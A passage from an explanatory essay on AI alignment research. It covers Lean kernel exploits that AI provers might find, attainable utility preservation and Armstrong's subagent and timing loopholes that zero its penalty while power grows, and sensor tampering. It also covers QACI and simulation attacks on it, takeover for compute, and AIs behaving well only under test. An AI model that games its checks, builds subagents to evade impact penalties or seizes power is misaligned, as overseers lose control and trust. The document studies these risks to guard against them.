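Other results make the force seem less extreme. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) includes a version in which the fluid is already moving at the start and the force can be arbitrarily weak. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) prove that, for a fluid starting from rest, any smooth force has another force arbitrarily close to it that causes blowup, if closeness is measured loosely enough. Their proof brings the fluid to rest in one small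 region and inserts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blowup there. The theorem shows that such forces are common in this mathematical sense, but that does not make them any more likely to arise in a river.

### The case for accepting it

Córdoba sees nothing artificial about including a force. "All fluids we know of are under some kind of external force," he told Howlett. Fefferman's description gives gravity as an example, but stirring would be a better one, because uniform gravity changes only the pressure, not the velocity, in a fluid of constant density that fills all of space. Córdoba's general point still holds, and statement C was in the official description for 26 years. Fefferman told Quanta that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

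Realism also gives little reason to prefer the unforced version. Real fluids consist of molecules, so neither version describes water at the smallest scales. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the problem was not important for its direct physical applications, since engineers and meteorologists already know from experience how far they can trust their simulations.

None of these people disputes that C follows from the axioms, but they disagree about what the problem was for. "Navier–Stokes blowup" had splintered, much as "prime" did when mathematicians moved beyond the whole numbers. Experts had treated the forced and unforced questions as one because they expected both to have the same answer. When a proof settled only the forced question, people had to say which one they had cared about.

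The argument may soon end. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that a fluid can blow up without any force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists results from best digested to least, and places this one below the same result for frictionless fluids, which already had a Lean proof. The proof is 79 pages long, and *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that its central numerical calculation was not yet public. If the proof holds, A is false, C is true even without a force, and both versions of the question have the same answer. The only remaining dispute would be over who solved the prize problem.

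### Rules, credit and understanding

OpenAI wrote that it released the proof to report on its models' progress and did not intend to claim the prize. The institute's 2018 *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* do not allow anyone to submit a solution directly. A solution must appear in a refereed journal or an approved equivalent, withstand two years of examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute then decides whether the solution satisfactorily answers the official questions. It could not award a prize for OpenAI's proof before September 2028.

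The prize rules' safeguard against loopholes does not cover Navier–Stokes. For most of the Millennium Problems, if a counterexample shows only that the problem needs rewording or a special case removed, the institute can give its author a small award and keep the million dollars for the real solution. For Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, either a proof or a disproof goes through the standard procedure. That was sensible, since nobody knew which way the answer would go, but it left no special provision for a disproof that only exposed a flaw in the problem's statement.

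The Clay Mathematics Institute has not taken a side. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* of 11 September 2026, it shared the excitement that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its process deliberately unhurried. It published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* on 4 December 2026, after Alpöge had announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven prize problems. There the institute acknowledged that it wrote the rules when formal verification was much less developed, but maintained that the principles behind them still hold. Those principles cover both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding.

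The official statements don't mention a further purpose of the problem, which is understanding. In 2000 there was little need to, because anyone who proved C would have had to understand why it was true and would probably have explained it to colleagues. With AI systems, people can now obtain a proof without understanding it. Quanta reports that Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read", although Lean later verified their result on frictionless fluids. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, treats solving such problems as only a proxy for mathematical insight. On that view, even a perfect proof of the unforced version, with every symbol meaning what was intended, could leave most of the work of understanding still to be done.

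### Faults in the checker itself

The discussion so far assumes that a theorem accepted by Lean follows from Lean's axioms. Users infer this when the kernel accepts a proof, but the kernel is a human-written program, and in 2026 people found faults in it. These faults let Lean accept a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that did not follow from the axioms.

The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A more careful reading of the statement could not have exposed the false disproof, because the errors were in the proof and in the program that accepted it.

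Even a tiny fault in a proof checker's kernel can let someone prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and a few more lines will then prove the Collatz conjecture, its negation and any other statement. People who write proofs by hand are unlikely to stumble on such a fault. An AI system that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts a proof is more likely to find one, because it makes a vast number of attempts and gets the same reward for an exploit as for a real proof.

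The direct repair is to correct the kernel and recheck the stored proofs with it. This takes computer time but no new mathematics, and a proof that didn't depend on the fault will normally still pass. Users can also export a proof from Lean and check it with a separately written program, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust. Both programs would then have to wrongly accept a false theorem for it to go undetected. Like the redundancy in verified server software, this safeguard fails if both programmers misunderstand the same rule.

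Mario Carneiro wrote another checker, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself, so that people can try to prove it follows the rules of Lean's logic. They will still need some checker to accept that proof.

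## Attainable utility, a formula meant to limit an AI's power

An AI system that earns a reward for every proof Lean accepts loses no reward by damaging other things, because its reward depends only on proofs. Its designers could subtract a penalty for each kind of damage, but they would have to think of every kind beforehand. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed replacing these separate penalties with one formula, a method they called attainable utility preservation.

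One example is a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine because somebody specified its reward badly. The designers can correct the reward the next day, but the machine stays broken. Since the machine could have made many kinds of widget, breaking it leaves the robot worse at a wide range of goals, probably including the one the designers should have given it. The formula therefore penalises the robot for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, even goals picked at random. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the informal aim as building agents that have limited impact on the world and do not seek power on their own.

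### The formula

PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

V_AUP(s, a) = V(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here s is the current state of the world, a is the action under consideration and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The designers supply n auxiliary goals, each a reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues goal i as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. V is the reward for the task itself, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent maximises V_AUP. Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty the same whether the auxiliary rewards come in ones or in thousands.

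Suppose a warehouse robot can shorten its route by pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every time step the crate is on a mark on the floor, and another gives 1 for every time step the robot is at its charger. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, so rewards that begin n steps from now and continue forever have a total value of 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

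| Next action | Crate on the mark, Q₁ | Robot at the charger, Q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7.29 (starts in 3 steps) | 6.56 (starts in 4) |
| Push the crate into the corner | 0 (never) | 7.29 (starts in 3) |
| Step round the crate | 6.56 (starts in 4) | 6.56 (starts in 4) |

For the push, PENALTY is 7.29 + 0.73 = 8.02 and SCALE is 7.29 + 6.56 = 13.85. With λ at 0.67, the value in the original experiments, the robot loses 0.67 × 8.02/13.85, or about 0.39. It loses only 0.04 by stepping round the crate. If the task is worth 1 point, a slightly shorter route does not justify the push.

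The push also brought the robot closer to its charger, and the formula penalised that gain as well as the loss of the crate. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. A switched-off agent can't pursue any goal, so disabling its off-switch raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. If the formula counted only losses, the agent could disable the switch without penalty.

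### Grid worlds and green cells

The first tests used five tiny grid worlds, where an agent could move in four directions or do nothing. The experimenters generated 30 auxiliary goals at random. They compared the full method with versions that each changed one design choice, with an agent that had no penalty, and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

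| Side effect to avoid | Methods that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner | No penalty |
| Bumping into a person | No penalty |
| Disabling an off-switch | No penalty; relative reachability; penalising losses only; comparing with the starting state; learning without a model of the world |
| Saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back to break | Relative reachability; comparing with a world where the agent never acted |
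| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Comparing with the starting state |

The full method, which had a perfect model of its small world and looked nine steps ahead, passed all five tests. The version without a model compared only one step of action with one step of inaction, which was too short to measure the full effect of disabling the off-switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.4 per cent. Staying on forever is then worth 250. But an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so the formula gives a difference of 1 instead of 250.

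In the crate world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This supports the method's premise that one act of destruction tends to interfere with many unrelated goals.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to a much larger game, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned rewards for making grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward. With a single auxiliary goal that a neural network had derived from random exploration, the agent caused 28, 39 and 63 per cent of the side effects of an unpenalised agent on three tasks, and about 75 per cent on a fourth. It earned less reward than the unpenalised agent on only one of the four. An agent with a cruder penalty,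 on any change to the cells, disturbed the green ones less on two of the tasks but earned less reward.

Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although more had worked better in the small grids, and Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why. The agent stopped moving when they set λ too high. Still, the formula reduced damage that nobody had specified, as its designers had hoped.

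### A second robot

The agent did not build another machine in any of these tests. In a series of posts in early 2020, Stuart Armstrong considered what would happen if it could. The example in *Appendix* is a robot at one end of a long corridor, with a reward for pressing a blue button at the other end. Alcoves along the wall contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which stands for becoming very powerful. The one auxiliary goal is to be on a red button, which a robot can reach only by teleporting.

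Suppose the red button is worth 100, and each step of delay again reduces that value by a tenth. The robot starts two moves from an alcove and needs one more to teleport, so its attainable utility is 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. A step closer would raise this to 81, and a step further away would lower it to 65.6. A heavy enough penalty works as intended here, because the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from an alcove, and presses the blue button without gaining the power to teleport.

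But the robot can do better if there are spare parts within reach:

1. It assembles a second robot in the next square. It is still two moves from an alcove, so its attainable utility is 72.9 whether it builds or waits, and the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the second robot to stand still for two turns and then do whatever gets the blue button pressed. Because of the pause, switching on the second robot makes no difference to how soon the first could reach the red button. The penalty is again zero.
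3. The first robot does nothing from then on. The formula now compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero for ever.
4. The second robot steps into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and presses it, which earns the first robot its reward.

The plan is worthwhile whenever building takes a few turns less than walking. The formula keeps its original meaning throughout, and its answer is right, since the first robot is no better at reaching the red button than before. But the designers wanted to prevent any robot with their robot's goal from becoming powerful, and now there is one that can go anywhere. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures the method protects "are the agent's own options".

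One repair is to compare the world with one in which the agent had never acted, so that the agent cannot cancel the penalty by stopping. Looking several steps ahead, as the full method did in the grid worlds, has much the same effect once the first robot has gone idle. Armstrong examines this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The second robot is then less free, because the first must still have about the same attainable utility as in the comparison world. Even so, the two robots together can usually gain power that the formula would have prevented a single robot from gaining. The penalty for losing power remains much more effective, because the first robot would still incur it by crippling itself.

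Another repair is to count the second robot's power too. This requires a definition of a "subagent", a machine that acts on the first agent's behalf. Armstrong replaces the second robot with a boulder that the first robot sets rolling towards the blue button. Nobody would measure the boulder's power to reach the red button. But a robot with a fixed program has no more choice about where it goes than a boulder has, so it is hard to say why the formula should count the robot and not the boulder.

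The agent can use this trick without building anything. Armstrong argues more generally that because the penalty measures what the agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that disables its ability to turn can roll straight past the red button without penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button.

### Turner's replies and amendments

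Turner accepted that the agent could make the formula stop tracking its real power, and called this the "primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". A reader suggested that a robust measure would need something like the rules people use to hold parents responsible for what their child breaks. Turner thought "responsibility" was a distraction and that a simple formula might still work.

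Turner's main amendment drops the auxiliary goals and penalises the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. An agent gains power to do better at its own goal, so a gain in power should increase this ability. A second robot that kept the agent's measured ability low would also defeat the agent's purpose in building it. Turner also proposed ignoring reward that the agent collects immediately and penalising only increases in ability.

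This closes the loophole in the choice of auxiliary goals, but Armstrong answered with a version of the trick that relies on timing. Suppose the second robot takes ten turns to build. If the first robot finishes it on time, the second robot's program makes both robots waste one turn before it starts work. If the first robot pauses for a turn and finishes late, the second starts work at once. Work starts at the same moment either way, so at every stage continuing to build is worth exactly as much as doing nothing, and the penalty is zero. Turner listed this among the remaining problems. None of the other improvements had solved it, though Turner did not think that made it insurmountable.

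Victoria Krakovna, who had developed relative reachability at DeepMind, objected to the amendment for a different reason. Suppose an AI system's task is to design new viruses, and one escapes and causes a pandemic. The amended formula would not penalise the system for the pandemic, because the pandemic does not make it better at designing viruses, but would penalise it for reading a biology textbook. Turner agreed that this version was unsuitable for preventing side effects like the damage to the green cells, but defended it as a way to stop a superhuman system from seizing power. The thesis named both purposes together, and in the early tests one formula had seemed to serve both. The amendment made it necessary to choose between them, much as OpenAI's proof did with the forced and unforced versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

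Even the narrower purpose was hard to define precisely. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours or switch to better steel. People who understand factories could disagree about each of these, and anyone writing a formula would have to decide them all.

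The original penalty is therefore still useful for reducing side effects in systems that can't plan around it, and the best evidence for this comes from the SafeLife game. The objection rules out both versions as limits on a very capable system. In 2020 Turner gave a 65 per cent chance that some version would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks in systems less capable than people, and a 25 per cent chance that there is a simple formula that prevents catastrophes. Turner and Krakovna both later moved on to other work. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from separate overseers, such as smaller AI models. If the baseline is doing nothing, an idle robot still incurs no penalty, so the overseers would have to recognise what the robot was building before it finished.

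### Tampering with carbon dioxide detectors

Armstrong and Gorman described the failure of attainable utility as splintering or, equally, as a broken correlation, and compared it with the AI system whose reward rises as carbon dioxide readings fall. Suppose the air contains 430 parts per million of the gas, and the system seals every detector in a box of air containing 300. The reward formula averages the readings correctly, and each detector correctly measures the air around it. The mistake is to treat the air in the boxes as representative of the air outside. Anyone with a portable detector could discover this in an afternoon, and everyone would agree on what had gone wrong.

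Tampering is not always so easy to identify. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong imagines a system tasked with raising air pressure. If it builds a small dome round each barometer and pumps in air, it has plainly tampered with the readings. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really does rise and the barometers are right, though the designers would be horrified.

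The two robots in the corridor are closer to the second case. Even with perfect sensors and a perfect model of the corridor, the first robot's attainable utility would be 72.9. An inspector would find that figure correct and would have to measure something else to report a fault. The natural candidate is the combined power of the first robot and everything it has set in motion, which brings back the problem of the boulder.

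## QACI, a goal for AI written wholly in mathematics

The robots in Armstrong's corridor never had to revise their model. Their goals assigned a number to each state in that model, such as 100 for being on the red button. If a robot switched to a model with different states, its goal would assign them no numbers. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, a machine has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its model describes temperature as the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not include atoms at all, so a machine that switches to one has to translate its goal before it can plan how to achieve it.

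### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of states. A model gives the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A map φ translates every state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into a mixture of old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it translates into:

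U\*(new state) = sum over old states of φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map from the old model to the new one. One can predict the result of an action directly in the new model, or translate the state into the old model, predict the result there and translate it back. Better maps bring the two predictions closer together. De Blanc adds up the mismatches for all actions and sensor readings, in both directions, and a computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

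Suppose a machine's old model of a lamp has two states, off and on, and its goal assigns 1 to "on" and 0 to "off". In the new model the lamp can be off, dim or bright. The "on" button gives dim or bright light with equal probability, the "off" button turns the lamp off, and the machine's sensor detects only whether there is any light. The best φ translates both dim and bright into "on", and the reverse map translates "on" into an even mixture of the two. These maps leave no mismatch, so dim and bright both get a value of 1. An owner who wants to read by the lamp would value them differently, but neither model contains information about reading.

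De Blanc tested the method on a corridor that the agent first believes has four cells and then discovers has five. The agent can move left or right and can detect each end. The search settled on different maps from different starting points, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
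| Value if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | about ½ | 1 | 0 |

The goal of de Blanc's agent was to stand at the right end, old cell 4, and the translated goal still sends it there. The last row applies the same map to a harder goal, old cell 3. That cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right, but in the longer corridor those descriptions pick out different cells. The method favors the one next to the right end. Someone who chose cell 3 because of a power socket two steps from the left end would want the other. The goal has splintered, and the method selects between the two cells without any information about what the goal was for.

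The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions. De Blanc deliberately ignores the labels on the states, so only the actions "left" and "right" and the sensor readings distinguish the two ends of the corridor. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models.

### Goals about sensor readings

The possible sensor readings stay the same when the model changes, so a designer could define the goal in terms of them and never have to translate it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. It receives a reward as one of its inputs and acts to maximize the total. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the outside world, and the reward is only a proxy for it that the agent may manipulate. The AI system that seals carbon dioxide detectors in boxes of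 clean air also has a goal defined by sensor readings.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, points out a less obvious fault. An agent like AIXI prefers simple hypotheses, and it measures simplicity in terms of its own sensor readings. The hypothesis that everything continues as before, except that the laws of physics change when every pixel of the camera turns black, is only slightly longer than the same hypothesis without the exception. The agent would therefore take seriously the possibility that throwing a towel over its camera breaks physics. Described from outside, the event is a cloth landing on a small object, and nobody would expect the laws of physics to depend on that.

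Such an agent also needs what Kosoy and Appel call bridge rules, which translate between the physical state of the universe and pixel values. A goal about sensor readings is immune to ontology shift, but the agent still has to work out how the readings depend on the world.

### A question in a random file

QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, defines an AI's goal by what a person would have written in a file. It was the main project of Tamsin Leake's organisation, Orthogonal. Leake and Persson build up the formula in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, and Leake explains the reasons for it in a companion fictional dialogue.

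The plan begins with a physical event. Before anyone starts the AI, a computer generates a random file, perhaps several gigabytes long, and a person opens it. If the file contained a question, the person would think about it for, say, a week and then save an answer. The file contains only noise, so the person answers nothing. But the formula specifies what the person would have answered if the file had contained a question the designers chose, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions.

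In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. Consider every universe that a computer could generate, with more weight on those that have simple starting states.
2. In each universe, find the places where the random file occurs.
3. Replace the file there with one of the same length that contains the question, padded with zeros.
4. Run the universe forwards and find the answer.
5. Read the answer as a mathematical function that gives each action available to the AI a score between 0 and 1.
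6. Average these functions over all the universes and places, weighted by how well each place fits. The AI's goal is to output the action with the highest average score.

The universes are runs of an idealised quantum computer. Later moments in a run count for less, with the weight of moment n proportional to 1/(n + 1)². Leake rejects halving the weight at each moment because it would make any universe as old as ours negligible. After 100 moments, halving would leave less than one part in 10³⁰ of the initial weight, whereas the chosen rule leaves about one part in 10,000.

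The AI gives a single output and then halts. Leake suggests that the output could be a command for a Linux computer, and expects that it would build and start a better AI.

A week is a short time to write down a complete theory of good actions, but the person's answer can be a formula that reruns the calculation with a new question, including notes from the previous week. The formula can also run several of these imaginary weeks in parallel, so that if the person falls ill in one, the work can continue in the others. Leake sees this as a way to let someone reflect for a very long time before settling on any values.

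Nobody could carry out the calculation, which involves simulating whole universes. *The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) argues that this is no objection, because the formula only has to identify the right answer, and the AI can find that answer by easier means. Leake similarly points out that people can guess what a friend is thinking without simulating the universe from the Big Bang.

### Why a file and not a diamond

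Unlike a diamond, a file is already a string of bits, and it stays the same string whether physicists describe the disk as atoms or as quantum fields. Leake also wants something very unlikely to occur anywhere else by accident. A random one-gigabyte file meets this requirement because it is one of 2 to the power of 8 billion possibilities, whereas diamonds are common and borderline cases of happiness are easy to find.

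The formula has no term for happiness, so if happiness matters, the person has to explain how in their answer. QACI therefore splits a hard problem into two, finding the file and trusting the person, and almost all of the mathematics is about finding the file.

### How the formula finds the file

The bits on a disk are physical, so something has to connect the string in the formula to the state of a universe. Leake and Persson use a pair of programs, f and g. Program f takes the complete state ω of a universe and splits it into the string b and everything else, τ. Program g puts a state together from a string and everything else:

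f(ω) = (b, τ)

g(b′, τ) = ω′, where f(ω′) = (b′, τ) for every string b′ of the same length

Suppose a universe consists of the six digits 5 0 7 7 1 3, and the file is 77. Program f can read the third and fourth digits as the file and the other four as everything else. g replaces the file with 42 by writing 5 0 4 2 1 3. A program that ignores the universe and always returns 77 does not qualify, because it must return 42 after the replacement.

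But some unwanted pairs qualify. For example, f could read the first two digits, 50, and add 27 to get 77, while g subtracts 27 before writing to the same place. To insert 42, g writes 15, which f reads back as 42. The pair satisfies both equations even though it treats the wrong digits as the file.

The formula gives such pairs little influence by weighting each pair roughly as follows:

weight = simplicity of f and g × similarity of pasts ÷ running time

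The unwanted pair is longer because it has to contain the number 27. This hardly matters for a file of two digits, but to "find" a random gigabyte in the wrong place, the programs would generally need to contain about a gigabyte of random data. In a version of the simplicity measure that Leake and Persson suggest, every extra bit of program divides the pair's weight by four, so 8 billion extra bits reduce it to practically nothing. Running time matters much less, since doubling it only halves the weight. The remaining factor gives more weight to replacements that leave the universe's earlier history much as it was.

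The pair that adds 27 resembles one of Putnam's permuted interpretations. No further axiom could exclude those, but a preference for short programs does exclude this pair. A program's length depends on the programming language, but changing the language normally changes the length by far less than a gigabyte. This use of simplicity is the strongest part of QACI, and it depends on the file being both long and random.

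### Copies and planted answers

The margin is much smaller between two places that both contain the file. If one needs a program 20 bits shorter than the other, it gets 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times the weight, other things being equal. A backup on the next desk would probably do no harm, because the same person would give much the same answer, but a copy whose "answer" somebody else controls would be dangerous.

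Kosoy and Appel describe how this could happen to an agent that reasons from its own observations. A superintelligent AI in a hypothetical universe simulates the agent's surroundings with simpler bridge rules than the real world's, so the agent becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation. The simulator then changes the simulation at a well-chosen moment so that the agent takes an irreversible action in the simulator's favour. QACI's location step is vulnerable to a similar attack, because a simulator could store the file where a very short program would find it and supply its own answer.

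An attacker closer to home could be a later AI that fills as much of its surroundings as it can with false answers. An early version of the plan, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, allowed the question and answer to be anywhere in time, including after the AI's launch, and listed this among the ways it could go wrong. Leake and Persson's version has several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | What remains uncertain |
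|---|---|---|
| Two more large files, one from before the question and one from after it but before the AI's launch | Finding the question in the wrong universe or at the wrong time | Whether an alien AI could forge all the files |
| For each pair of programs, use only the closest match in time | Finding false answers that an AI planted later | Whether the weights really favour the intended moment |
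| A signature on the answer, which takes a lot of computation to produce | Mistaking ordinary data for an answer | Whether a suitable way of calculating it exists |
| A bargaining rule in place of the average | Letting a hostile scoring function threaten the others | Which rule to use |

The two extra files would contain things like the AI's code, an explanation of the plan, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. They make it harder for an unrelated universe to qualify. But in some interpretations of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a random process happens in some branch of the universe. Leake does not know whether an alien AI could use this to produce any file that people on Earth might choose, and asks for help from someone who knows more physics.

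The signature is a code calculated from the answer and the question. People must be able to produce it, but the AI must not, even by methods nobody has thought of yet. Calculating it must also take longer than f and g are allowed to run, or they could calculate the signature themselves instead of finding it in the world. Leake and Persson suggest a code that requires a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary computers. They have no formal definition that would guarantee these properties.

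The bargaining rule matters because an attacker can change the AI's choice without holding most of the weight. Suppose the correct places hold 60 per cent of the weight, and the person's function gives a good action 0.9 and a harmful one 0.3, having partly missed the harm. If the other 40 per cent is noise that averages 0.5 for every action, the good action's weighted average is 0.74 and the harmful one's is 0.38. If a single attacker controls that 40 per cent and gives the good action 0 and the harmful one 1, the averages are 0.54 and 0.58, so the AI chooses the harmful action. Leake and Persson consider replacing the average with Appel's Rose rule, but mark both options as tentative.

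Even if the calculation finds the right place, it can return a bad answer. Somebody might launch a dangerous AI during the imaginary week, which Leake lists as an unsolved problem. Also, if the person finds an English sentence in the file, they can infer that they are probably part of the calculation, because a random generator practically never produces one. Leake thinks people who understand the plan well enough could accept this and carry on, though that would be hard.

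### The AI's other effects on the world

The AI's task is purely mathematical, so, like "prove theorem T", it places no limits on what the AI does to the world. Leake accepts this and writes that such an AI would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power. Engineers therefore have to confine the AI so that it can affect the world only through the action it outputs. The success of this confinement is a domain assumption, which the formula can't make true.

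A reader of Leake's dialogue objected that the plan probably needs a strongly superintelligent AI to work. The reader would prefer a system whose abilities people could increase gradually, just far enough to end the immediate danger. The objection is a good one, because with a weaker AI people could check whether the formula had found the right file before anything irreversible happened, while an AI clever enough to estimate QACI's result might also be clever enough to escape.

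Other readers asked whose values the formula would find. In a comment on *The formal goal is a pointer*, one reader asked whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the right values but made mistakes, or would have done harm however long they reflected. The post's author was 60 per cent confident that nearly everyone would arrive at almost the same values with enough rationality and a good enough decision theory. The reader replied that even their own values might change if somebody gave them "keys-to-the-universe", and wanted the AI to follow a trustworthy social process instead of one person's reflection. The formula could accommodate that if the person's answer described such a process, but that person would still choose the process.

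### Kosoy's physicalist proposals

Kosoy and Appel's own remedy is to attach value to computations instead of physical states. In their theory, each hypothesis about the universe can have its own kind of physical state, such as particles in one and fields in another, but the list of possible programs is the same in all of them. A calculator working out 7 × 8, for example, runs the same computation whether it is made of silicon chips or brass gears. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs a universe runs. Roughly, a universe is running a program if a different result from that program would contradict the physical facts.

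For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics used to define "diamond". The agent can then discover quantum fields without losing its goal, as long as the fields carry out those computations. But the designer still has to choose the physics for the definition, and a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a diamond would seem to count as much as a physical one.

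Kosoy and Appel also considered having each hypothesis include a map from its physical states to the things the agent values, much like de Blanc's φ. They rejected this because an attacker's hypothesis could come with a conveniently short map, which would bring back the problem of the simulated copy.

In the original form of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can never count it as bad that another computation runs, so it cannot prefer an empty universe to one full of suffering. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) considers a version without this restriction.

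Kosoy later used the theory in a plan called PreDCA, which inspired QACI. As Leake describes it, the AI looks for the agent that caused it to exist, checks that this is the intended human user, works out the user's goals and pursues them. The check is difficult because a loose definition of such an agent might also fit a nearby fly or the process of evolution. Leake chose files for QACI partly to avoid defining a person mathematically, but QACI, unlike PreDCA, depends on someone's answer to a strange question.

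### Where the research stands

In *Orthogonal*, the organisation's 2023 founding announcement, Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". As of 2026, QACI is still only a proposal. Leake thinks it is too dangerous to publish work on making an AI pursue a formal goal, so outsiders can judge only the goal itself.

Kosoy now leads research at CORAL, and in 2025 published papers on the theory of learning that underlies the physicalist proposals. In 2026 researchers tested a small agent based on this theory. The agent chooses actions by their worst-case results, and it did better in the worst case than ordinary learning agents when some probabilities were unknown. This is evidence for the theory of learning, but the experiment did not test the step from physics to computations.

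### What happens to ontology shift

If a computer could generate our universe, QACI removes the crisis that de Blanc described, which is an advantage over a goal about diamonds. An AI that replaces atoms with quantum fields in its model of physics changes its estimate of which universe it is in. It does not have to translate its goal, because the goal already covers both universes and uses the same programs and strings in each.

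This approach depends on one very general picture of the world, in which everything is a computation. Leake argues that a computer can approximate a universe with continuous quantities to any precision by repeating the calculation with more and more digits. When a character in the dialogue asks whether the formula could be repaired if the picture were wrong, another answers that it would depend on how the picture was wrong. That answer is reasonable during research, but it does not help once the AI has given its only output.

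QACI also moves part of the difficulty to the choice between copies of the file. If the formula chose a copy in an alien's simulation, the string would have failed to identify the intended disk, as the indicator at Three Mile Island failed to show the valve's position. No concept would have splintered, because everyone at Orthogonal would know which disk they meant. The operators at Three Mile Island could in principle have sent somebody to look at the valve, but nobody can inspect all computable universes to see which copy has the most weight.

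QACI leaves the concepts most likely to splinter, such as happiness and harm, to the person's answer. This is better than fixing them in a formula in advance, because the person can notice that a concept has two natural continuations and think about which to choose. But if the person answers with a function that defines happiness in terms of today's neuroscience, the AI will have the same problem with neurons that de Blanc's machine had with atoms.

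## Verification of AI systems against a world model

Leake's AI would get one chance to produce the right output, and nobody could check it first. By contrast, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that an AI system be allowed to act only after a separate program has checked its behaviour against a mathematical description of the world. People would need to trust the checking program, the description of the world and a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, but they would not need to understand or trust the AI itself.

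The proposal is a response to the limits of testing. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a mishap, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions on the road stay as they were during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars after getting used to them. A clever AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only until it is over.

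### Three parts and a deduction

The scheme has a world model, which predicts what may follow from each action, a safety specification, which describes acceptable outcomes, and a verifier, which compares the two. Let π be the AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed and done so far, and let m be the world model. The safety specification ψ then gives a number:

ψ(π, m), between 0 and 1

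For a driverless car, this might be the probability of driving for an hour without hitting anybody. The verifier calculates the number or finds a reliable bound on it, and the car may drive if the result lies in a permitted range, such as above 0.999999. The guarantee applies only to a world that behaves as the model m describes.

| Zave and Jackson's scheme | Guaranteed safe AI | Driverless car |
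|---|---|---|
| W, domain assumptions | World model | How brakes work and how fast pedestrians move |
| S, behaviour at the boundary | The AI's policy, or limits on its outputs | Which commands go to the brakes and steering |
| ⊢, the deduction | Verifier | A proof that these commands prevent collisions |
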